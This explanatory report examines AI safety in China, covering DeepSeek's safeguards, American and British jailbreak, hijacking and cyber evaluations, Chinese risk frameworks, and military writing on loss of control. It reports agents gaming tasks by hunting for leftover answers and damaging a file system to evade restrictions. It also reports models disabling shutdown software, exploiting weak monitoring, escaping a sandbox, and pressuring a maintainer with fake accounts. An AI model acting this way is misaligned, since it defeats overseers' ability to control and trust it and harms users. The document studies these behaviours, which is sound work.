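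*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its 2026 models, runs to more than 50 pages, and its table of contents lists no section on safety. DeepSeek compared V4 with its rivals on knowledge, mathematics, coding, Chinese writing and office work. It also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether the model was good enough to be their main coding tool. The conclusion's plans for future work cover simpler design, more stable training, speed and better data, but not safeguards. In September 2026 DeepSeek released the weights of a newer model and, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), announced a record for open-source models on cybersecurity tasks.

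### Liang Wenfeng and the "untrustworthy" agents

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public, so outsiders have looked elsewhere for his views on safety. In the Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) pointed to a recent DeepSeek paper that Liang co-authored, which she said "bluntly warns" that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns about risks to computer infrastructure. Liang is the last of its more than 100 authors. The paper describes the system that DeepSeek uses to train and test agents in sandboxes, which are temporary, isolated computing environments. The system has several units, and a single unit runs about three million sandboxes a day. The paper calls agents' execution of tasks "untrustworthy" because agents may corrupt files, use up resources or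 disrupt other work on the same machines. It does not discuss catastrophes or loss of control over AI in general.

Huang and colleagues report that some of their agents cheated by searching for leftover answers instead of solving the task. When the engineers restricted what agents could read, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Other agents crashed machines by accident. Huang and colleagues say the controls they added deal with only part of the problem.

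DeepSeek had a business reason to study this behaviour, since cheating spoils training results and crashes interrupt the work. But its engineers were also seeing, on a small scale, the problem TC260 described that same month in Framework 3.0, in which models break rules to get a better score, and they published what they saw. This casts doubt on Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers are not yet advanced enough to feel the risks, at least for this kind of misbehaviour.

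According to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with potential investors, Liang repeatedly named "restraint" as a core part of DeepSeek's vision. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, connects the word to low prices and open-source models, though it is easy to misread as a commitment to safety. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic.

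### The American government's evaluation in 2025

Outsiders began testing DeepSeek's safeguards as soon as R1 became popular. Most of these tests involve jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2 February 2025) reported that every attempt in one such test had worked.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published a much broader evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The official summary, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports four results that bear on safety:

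- **Harmful requests.** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8%.
- **Hijacking.** An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.
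- **Dangerous capability.** The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Censorship.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Only the first and third results are closely related to catastrophic risk. DeepSeek's models were more likely to agree to help an attacker, which raises the risk, but less capable of doing so, which lowers it. Hijacking mainly harms the people who use an agent, although it could become a larger danger if companies let agents run important systems. The censorship result concerns political security and does not measure whether a model is dangerous.

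CAISI was not a neutral evaluator. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore had a reason to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly.

But some findings in CAISI's later reports do not fit Lutnick's message. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

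### Tests of the 2026 models

The evaluation of V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not safeguards. FAR.AI, an American research group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, tested the safeguards in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The researchers sent V4 Pro requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when asked plainly. When the researchers used three kinds of attack that needed little skill, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests, and its answers remained detailed and competent. One of these attacks had been public since an earlier DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged.

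Struppek and colleagues had no political assignment, but they reported no results for American models, so their study cannot show that DeepSeek is worse than its rivals. It does show that V4 Pro's perfect score on plain requests was very weak evidence that the model was safe. China's regulators could easily miss this weakness, because the filing standard measures how often a model declines forbidden questions.

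Safeguards also vary among Chinese developers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and described its safeguards as mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Even with a jailbreak, the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved attacking real software flaws without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

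CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. It tested the American models' safeguards as the public encounters them, including any separate filters the developer runs around the model. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. This is a fair way to compare what users can get from each model, but it exaggerates the difference between the models themselves. It may also understate how safe a Chinese company's own chatbot is.

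Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

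In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group published tests of DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found stronger safety controls in the company's latest model than in earlier versions. But the model could still turn off shutdown software, exploit weak monitoring, and obey deceptive instructions in long tasks. These tests are more relevant to loss of control than anything in CAISI's 2025 evaluation. Since a Chinese group published these results about China's most famous AI company, Beijing evidently does not suppress all bad news about the safety of Chinese models.

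### Misbehaviour during tests in both countries

Models have also misbehaved during tests without being asked to. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3 got past a UK AI Security Institute test sandbox in August 2026, although Thorbecke credits the finding to Frontier Security, a US group. A month earlier, in one of the institute's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, as the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

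Two incidents are too few to rank the countries, and the institute had turned off Mythos 5's safeguards against hacking. But Anthropic scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a model's misbehavior in a test is poor evidence that its developer is unusually careless. What the developer does afterwards, such as whether it investigates and publishes its findings, is better evidence of how careful it is.

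### Why DeepSeek's safeguards are weak

A company that did not care whether its models were dangerous would get scores like DeepSeek's, but so would one with a small safety budget, a policy of releasing open weights, or a belief that its models are not yet capable enough to need strong protection. People who cite the scores as proof of recklessness assume the first explanation.

A developer that publishes a model's weights knows that other people can remove its safeguards, so it may see little point in spending much on them. In November 2026, someone broke into a service run by Prime Intellect, an American company that hosts AI models, and replaced DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash with an already public copy whose safeguards had been largely removed. The company says in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* that the original refused 98 of 100 prompts in a standard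 test of harmful requests and the altered copy refused one. The altered copy was just as capable as the original.

However, developers can release open weights and still use safeguards. GLM-5.2, also an open-weight model, resisted attacks better than other Chinese models. FAR.AI also tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have added filters or blocked a known attack at any time.

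A model that cannot help a terrorist much needs less protection than one that can. Lower capability was therefore a reasonable excuse for R1, but a weaker one for V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5. It hardly applies to V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek described as the best open-source model for cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, helps to test whether openness or low capability explains why DeepSeek's models complied with more malicious requests. It is also an open-weight model, and it was about as capable as DeepSeek's R1-0528. In a table that CAISI published that December, gpt-oss scored higher on two hacking benchmarks (42% against 36%, and 50% against 36%) and lower on difficult science questions (71% against 81%). NIST's summary gives only a combined figure of 8% for the American models' compliance with malicious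 requests. If that is an average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most about a third of the requests, compared with 94% for R1-0528. So OpenAI protected a similar open model much better than DeepSeek did, and neither openness nor low capability can account for most of the gap.

For most of this period, DeepSeek had far less to spend than OpenAI, and a small company might reasonably put its few engineers to work on the model itself. DeepSeek trained R1 for $294,000, according to Security Boulevard. In mid-2026 it raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round and said it would at least double the size of every department, according to The Strategist. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company sought the money after Anthropic released Mythos, whose hacking abilities had shocked DeepSeek's staff. DeepSeek's hiring included staff for a new agent with cybersecurity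 capabilities.

A lack of money therefore cannot excuse weak safeguards in DeepSeek's future models. It does not fully excuse those in V4 Pro, which came out before the funding round, because blocking an attack that people had already shared on social media would have cost little. Making a model robust against new attacks is much harder, and no developer has fully managed it.

The unfixed weakness is the best evidence that safeguards were a low priority at DeepSeek in the spring of 2026. One possible reason is that the CAC does not check whether models help with weapons. Chinese developers evidently work on controlling their models' answers where the CAC does check, as it does on politics. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% when asked in English, and that R1-0528 was equally censored in Chinese.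 Politics is an imperfect comparison, because it is easier to make a model avoid a political subject than to make it withstand a determined attacker. But it suggests that a legal requirement would change DeepSeek's behaviour more than another voluntary pledge would.

Later in the year, DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of an updated V4 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to safety. Concordia AI published the evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, on 26 November 2026. According to the report, Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The two agreed on the payment in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome. Independent review of this kind is rare among both Chinese and American companies.

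The assessment is modest evidence of care, because DeepSeek risked having a respected organisation publish embarrassing results that it could not take back. DeepSeek may also have had commercial motives. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, so the company may have wanted an assessment that would satisfy European regulators and customers. The timing also weakens the evidence. If "0813" is a release date, as the number in R1-0528 was, the public had been using the model for more than three months when the assessment appeared. An evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned before a release, and that could delay it, would be stronger evidence.

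## Alignment and frontier safety research in China

Concordia AI, which later evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on a scheme for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Unlike TC260's frameworks and the AIIA's commitments, their 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework includes a point at which a developer should stop.

Chinese researchers now publish dozens of papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, so many people in China take catastrophic risk seriously. It is less clear whether their work changes what developers and regulators do.

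### How the framework grades a model

For each danger, the two organisations consider where people would use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities that would take. They then set a red line, which is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line, which is an early warning based on a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to that outcome.

The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. The developer of a red model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

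Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the scheme to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, nine American and one French, and none crossed a red line.

| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking exercises and carrying out attacks alone | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, correcting laboratory procedures, refusing dangerous questions | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
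| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception | Making statements that contradict the model's own beliefs; hiding abilities during tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing aligned | All green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
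| Collusion | Several agents working together to defraud people | No zone assigned |

DeepSeek's R1-0528 was one of the 18 models. The researchers first measured its general ability, and it scored 86.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, level with OpenAI's o4-mini. To test hacking, they had models break into servers to find a hidden piece of text, and analyse a software flaw and then write code that exploits it. R1-0528 stayed below the yellow line, so it was graded green for hacking. Each area is graded separately, so a model can be green for hacking and yellow for persuasion.

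The hacking tests measured what a model could do, and in July 2025 R1-0528 was not capable enough to cross the line. Its green grade does not mean that it would refuse to help a hacker, as CAISI's jailbreak tests showed two months later. A developer relying on this grade would need to repeat the tests with every stronger model.

The laboratory's guiding idea is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that capability and safety should rise together. On a graph of safety against capability, a developer that improved both at the same rate would move along a 45-degree line. The angle is a figure of speech, since capability and safety have no common unit. The idea is close to the official formula of giving development and *anquan* equal weight. The red lines are stricter, because they would stop a developer however quickly its safety work was improving. In the laboratory's own tests, the industry was falling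 below the 45-degree line, as newer models had gradually worse safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion.

### Results since 2025

In February 2026 the laboratory published an updated study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight Chinese and five American models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not test any DeepSeek models.

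In one experiment, the researchers mixed flawed examples into the data used to fine-tune a model. A 1% to 5% share of such examples was enough to make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share helped only slightly, so a developer would have to remove nearly all of them to be safe.

The researchers also studied agents that improve themselves by storing memories and building tools. These agents picked up unsafe shortcuts, and adding safety reminders to their instructions gave "only superficial protection". Newer reasoning models had become much more persuasive, but extra training reduced how much models' own opinions shifted under persuasion by up to 62%, without making them less capable.

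Liu and colleagues found that models quickly solved easy and moderately hard hacking exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered from a mistake. The American and British tests of Kimi K3 five months later showed that this limit had already risen.

Because such results date quickly, Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests models every few months. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. When it launched in 2025, the platform tested models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a May 2026 report under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.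 By August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so different tests may account for part of the rise.

### Work at universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University studied why a little extra training can undo a model's safety training. They trained models to behave well, fine-tuned them on examples of the opposite behaviour, and measured how fast the good behaviour disappeared. It declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached their behaviour before alignment. The researchers call this tendency to revert elasticity. They explain it mathematically by treating a model as a compressed version of its training data. The alignment data is tiny compared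 with the original text, so further training disproportionately erodes its effect. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in those trained on more text.

If Ji and colleagues are right, safeguards will become easier to remove as models grow. That is a problem for China's policy on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. The stripped copy of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash that appeared in November 2026 shows how completely they can be removed.

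A second group, from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, tried to repair DeepSeek's safeguards. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had R1 write about 15,000 examples of reasoning through harmful requests, with explicit instructions on when to refuse. They trained smaller models derived from R1 on these examples. The retrained models withstood harmful requests and jailbreaks better and kept their reasoning ability. The paper came out three months after R1, so DeepSeek had an inexpensive method to build on well before it released V4 Pro with a publicly known weakness. The method does not solve the problem that Ji and colleagues found, since a user could train the refusals away.

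In a March 2025 paper, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested copied themselves without human help in at least some trials, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models tended to do better. Four months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory put most of the 18 models it tested in the green zone for self-replication. The two groups used different tests and models, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show how much a reassuring rating depends on where researchers set the threshold.

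Zeng Yi's teams at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the city's safety institute have built a broader set of tests, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers also belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment means keeping AI aligned when it is more capable than people.

Other Chinese groups work on misuse. According to AI Safety in China, researchers have published work on safer versions of the AI models that biologists use to study proteins. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

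### How much research there is

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. The papers' subjects included misuse in biology and chemistry, tests for power-seeking, and "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model).

Chinese researchers were publishing about 36 AI safety papers a month by June 2025 and published 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

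Output has therefore roughly quadrupled in two years. The 2024 figure is an average and the later ones are single months, but the increase is probably too large to be explained by the choice of months. The total depends on which papers Concordia AI considers relevant to frontier safety. The count weights minor and important papers equally, and Chinese AI research has grown overall, so these figures cannot show whether safety is getting a larger share of researchers' attention.

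### Comparison with the United States and Britain

Counting papers is a poor way to compare the three countries, because American companies do much of their safety research themselves and publish much of it in documents about their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own alignment teams, which can study a model while it is still in training. In China, most of the leading groups are at universities and usually have to wait until a company releases a model. Shanghai AI Laboratory used models that were already available in both its studies.

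Earlier access to models and a large budget helped Britain's AI Security Institute reach more definite findings on biology than Shanghai AI Laboratory. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that models now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and at solving problems in laboratory work. Shanghai AI Laboratory concluded only that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and that a firmer judgement would require more detailed threat analysis.

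Nobody has published a total for what China spends on AI safety research. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk in October 2026, said that independent safety researchers there had "basically no money". EconoTimes reports that Chinese organisations received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, with less than a tenth going to scientific research of any kind. The figures do not list AI safety separately. Foreign foundations cannot easily fill the gap because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, which has to receive the money into its own bank account. Corvino argues that these rules favour researchers inside established institutions. Such researchers may have better access to officials, but are less free to embarrass them or a national champion such as DeepSeek.

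Developers in these countries also use the research differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks, none of them Chinese. Nine were American, counting Google DeepMind, and the others were from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

### Influence on regulators

Sceptics argue that China's safety researchers have little power, and Chinese law supports this view. In an interview that ChinAI describes, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Without required tests, regulators have no independent way to find out what a new model can do.

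Researchers have more influence over technical standards. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's AI Safety in China, his deputies come from CAICT, China's computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, included agent safety, safeguards and the grading of AI applications. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* also describes a major standards body's 90-page report on agents, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

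The researchers' vocabulary has also appeared in the Party's own press. In November 2026 *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations, which might threaten human survival. This describes misalignment, which Arcesati could not find in Xi's speech four months earlier. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers the *Qiushi* warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

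It is hard to tell how much of this language came from Chinese researchers. They could have passed it on through their committees and briefings, but Party writers can also read Western debates, and the idea of an intelligence explosion is decades old. Zhou's post is stronger evidence, because standards are the usual route from Chinese expert opinion to enforceable rules. But the state-led benchmark announced in July 2026, after Zhou's group had begun work, focused on data leaks and hallucinations.

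### Influence on developers

The sceptics' case is strongest on companies. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm could match results to 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813. Companies may have tested in private, and many of the earlier models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. But a research community with real influence over developers would presumably have got more of them to publish something.

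Chinese AI companies showed signs of paying more attention to safety in late 2026. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an evaluation that DeepSeek could not veto, and Concordia AI's newsletter reported a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In December, Thorbecke (2026) observed in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese AI companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Concordia AI also has contacts with American developers. It briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

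Three Z.ai employees worked with five people from Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Helping to write it is a step towards keeping the promise Z.ai made in Seoul, provided that the company applies the framework to its own releases.

The same month, jacquesthibs reported that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Developing such a model would fall under uncontrolled AI research, one of the seven areas for which Shanghai AI Laboratory set its lines. Under the laboratory's voluntary scheme, Z.ai would suspend work if the model crossed the red line, but the company would decide whether to run the tests.

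## Chinese military writing on AI warfare and loss of control

Voluntary red lines for companies do not apply to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Communist Party. The PLA has a stronger reason than any company to want powerful AI quickly, since its planners expect AI to help decide future wars. PLA authors often write about AI they cannot trust, but they usually mean AI that performs badly and only occasionally AI that escapes human control.

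### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gives the military modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization uses information technology to connect and direct them. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI. In intelligentized warfare, AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons.

The term "intelligentization" entered military discourse more than a decade ago and became a formal objective in the 2019 defence white paper, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Xi had told the Party Congress in 2017 that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. Sam Bresnick of CSET describes the white paper more modestly in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), writing that it noted the PLA's growing focus on "intelligence" in warfare. In 2020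 the National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict in its book on military strategy, according to Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025). However, when Bresnick wrote, the PLA had not yet published official guidance on how to fight such a war, and it kept its definitions deliberately vague.

The PLA hopes to use AI to find and attack targets faster than its enemy can. In a hypothetical attack, a drone films a column of vehicles. AI compares the film with satellite images, recognises the vehicles as missile launchers and sends their location to a headquarters, where other software drafts several plans of attack. A commander chooses one, and a swarm of drones finds its own way to the target. Bresnick reports that the PLA was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis and target recognition, and was reportedly developing neural networks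 to guide missiles, as well as autonomous vehicles for air, land and sea.

Speed makes human control harder, because people are slower than machines. Many of the Chinese experts Bresnick read expected humans to gradually leave the battlefield. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers expect AI and officers to share command decisions. *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, uses three standard terms for how far such sharing might go. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each action. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody supervises the machine.

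### What "loss of control" can mean in war

Chinese has no established definition of "loss of control" (失控) for AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). In general use, the word can mean that a machine no longer works according to its rules or its users' wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. A military writer could therefore use it for any of three dangers:

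- **Failure in battle.** A drone mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one and destroys it.
- **Escalation.** A warning system misreads an exercise as an attack and advises a commander to strike first. The system follows orders throughout, but the result is a war that nobody wanted.
- **Escape from command.** A system ignores an order to stop and prevents anyone from switching it off.

The usual Chinese remedy is to leave the final decision to a human. Requiring an officer to approve every strike might prevent the attack on the truck. It might also prevent the war, if the officer has enough time and other information to check the warning. But the requirement would not restrain a system that had stopped following orders.

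### Failure in battle

PLA authors have written extensively about unreliable AI. Bresnick collected 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the authors had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough. They feared that it would attack friendly forces, kill civilians or fight badly, and worried about poor data, weak technical standards and inadequate testing. They recommended ways to develop better systems, and Bresnick reports no proposal to do without AI.

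The same concerns appear in *PLA Daily*. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran a keyword search on more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 340 articles linked AI to data quality, and the yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Writers warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets, and that a system tested too narrowly could score well and still be incompetent. In June 2026 the newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

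*PLA Daily* also insists that commanders keep the final say. One article, quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), called for AI to "remain a tool guided by human judgment". Lim found 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly gave commanders final authority or responsibility, and 153 in 2025. But coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles that made the point rose only from about 5% to 6%.

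The writers mainly argue that only a human can bear responsibility for war. This argument would still apply if the machines became very reliable. They also argue that AI lacks originality and cannot respond to the unexpected as a commander can, an argument that weakens as AI improves.

Purges of senior officers are a likely source of bad data for China's military AI, but Lim found no article by military writers that connects the two. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of China's most experienced generals. Their removal left only Xi and one other member on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear are more likely to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that AI relying on their reports will inherit the exaggerations. Only weeks before the announcement, new disciplinary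 regulations had warned against "fabricated training results".

### Escalation

Chinese experts also worry that AI could start or widen a war. Many of those in Bresnick's study feared escalation, possibly to nuclear war. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* quotes an article by Bresnick that describes the escalation they feared as "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic."

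In January 2025, *PLA Daily* published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University (Rong and Hu, 2025). Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would favour the attacker, so the best defence would be to strike first, which would give each side more reason to fear the other. AGI might reduce miscalculation by improving intelligence, but better predictions could also make leaders overconfident. Nobody has fought a war with AGI, so a government might easily overestimate its enemy's abilities. They also mention a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

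Rong and Hu then argue that AGI weapons will deter an enemy much less if people keep the authority to fire, but that giving AGI this authority means machines will decide who lives and dies. They recommend human control but do not say how much deterrence China should give up for it.

Civilian scholars have put more of the blame on the United States. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely and could start an arms race. They want China to promote international rules and seek cooperation with Washington, but also to greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces, which could contribute to such a race.

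### Escape from human command

Rong and Hu go further than most military writers by asking whether people could still supervise and control an AGI that had surpassed them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who says he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They clearly mean AGI in the Western sense, because the newspaper's introduction defines it as human-level intelligence.

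They discuss remedies only briefly, writing that AI "must be 'aligned' to human values" and that people must strengthen oversight and keep AI under control. They do not explain how a military could test whether a system was aligned, or what it should do if the system failed. The article ends by urging readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

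The article shows that senior military academics had considered loss of control in the strongest sense by early 2025, but not that the idea spread. The translator found no follow-up in the PLA's writing of 2025 and 2026, which concentrated on practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. Lim counted articles about commanders' authority and about data but did not report a count for runaway AI, so these figures don't show how rare the subject is.

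China's defence ministry publicly raised the risk of losing control of AI on 11 March 2026. A journalist had asked about reports that the US Department of War wanted American technology companies to allow it unrestricted use of AI, and about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies risked "technological runaway", and that the disaster in the film *The Terminator*, in which a military AI turns on humanity, could come true.

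*Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, from China's Ministry of National Defense, gives Jiang's reply in Chinese and English. In the English version, he also says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", while the Chinese requires only that humans lead the military use of AI. AI Safety in China reports that an official white paper on arms control had already called for human control of weapon systems in November 2025. Jiang's warning is still weak evidence of what the PLA believes about its own systems, because he was criticising an adversary and announced no limit on Chinese systems.

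### What the published record leaves out

Every article in *PLA Daily* has official approval, so Lim treats the newspaper's insistence on human command as a position the military has committed itself to, not as proof of what officers think. Military writers' silence about purges corrupting data is also hard to interpret. They may not have noticed the problem, or they may know that they cannot blame Xi's campaign in print.

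The journal articles are somewhat more candid, since their authors were writing for other Chinese experts. But some authors are outside the PLA and probably know little about its secret systems, and those who do know may not be free to write about them. Censors could also have removed the most critical articles. Bresnick's collection ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, so it contains almost nothing about the models that now cause the most concern about loss of control.

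These sources don't show what PLA weapons can do without human approval or what rules their operators follow. A secret order could be stricter than the articles or contradict them.

### Is there a constituency for restraint?

SCSP argues that public PLA doctrine offers "little evidence of a constituency for restraint". In its view, China's main debate is about how to adopt AI quickly without weakening the Party's control, and the experts who worry about frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

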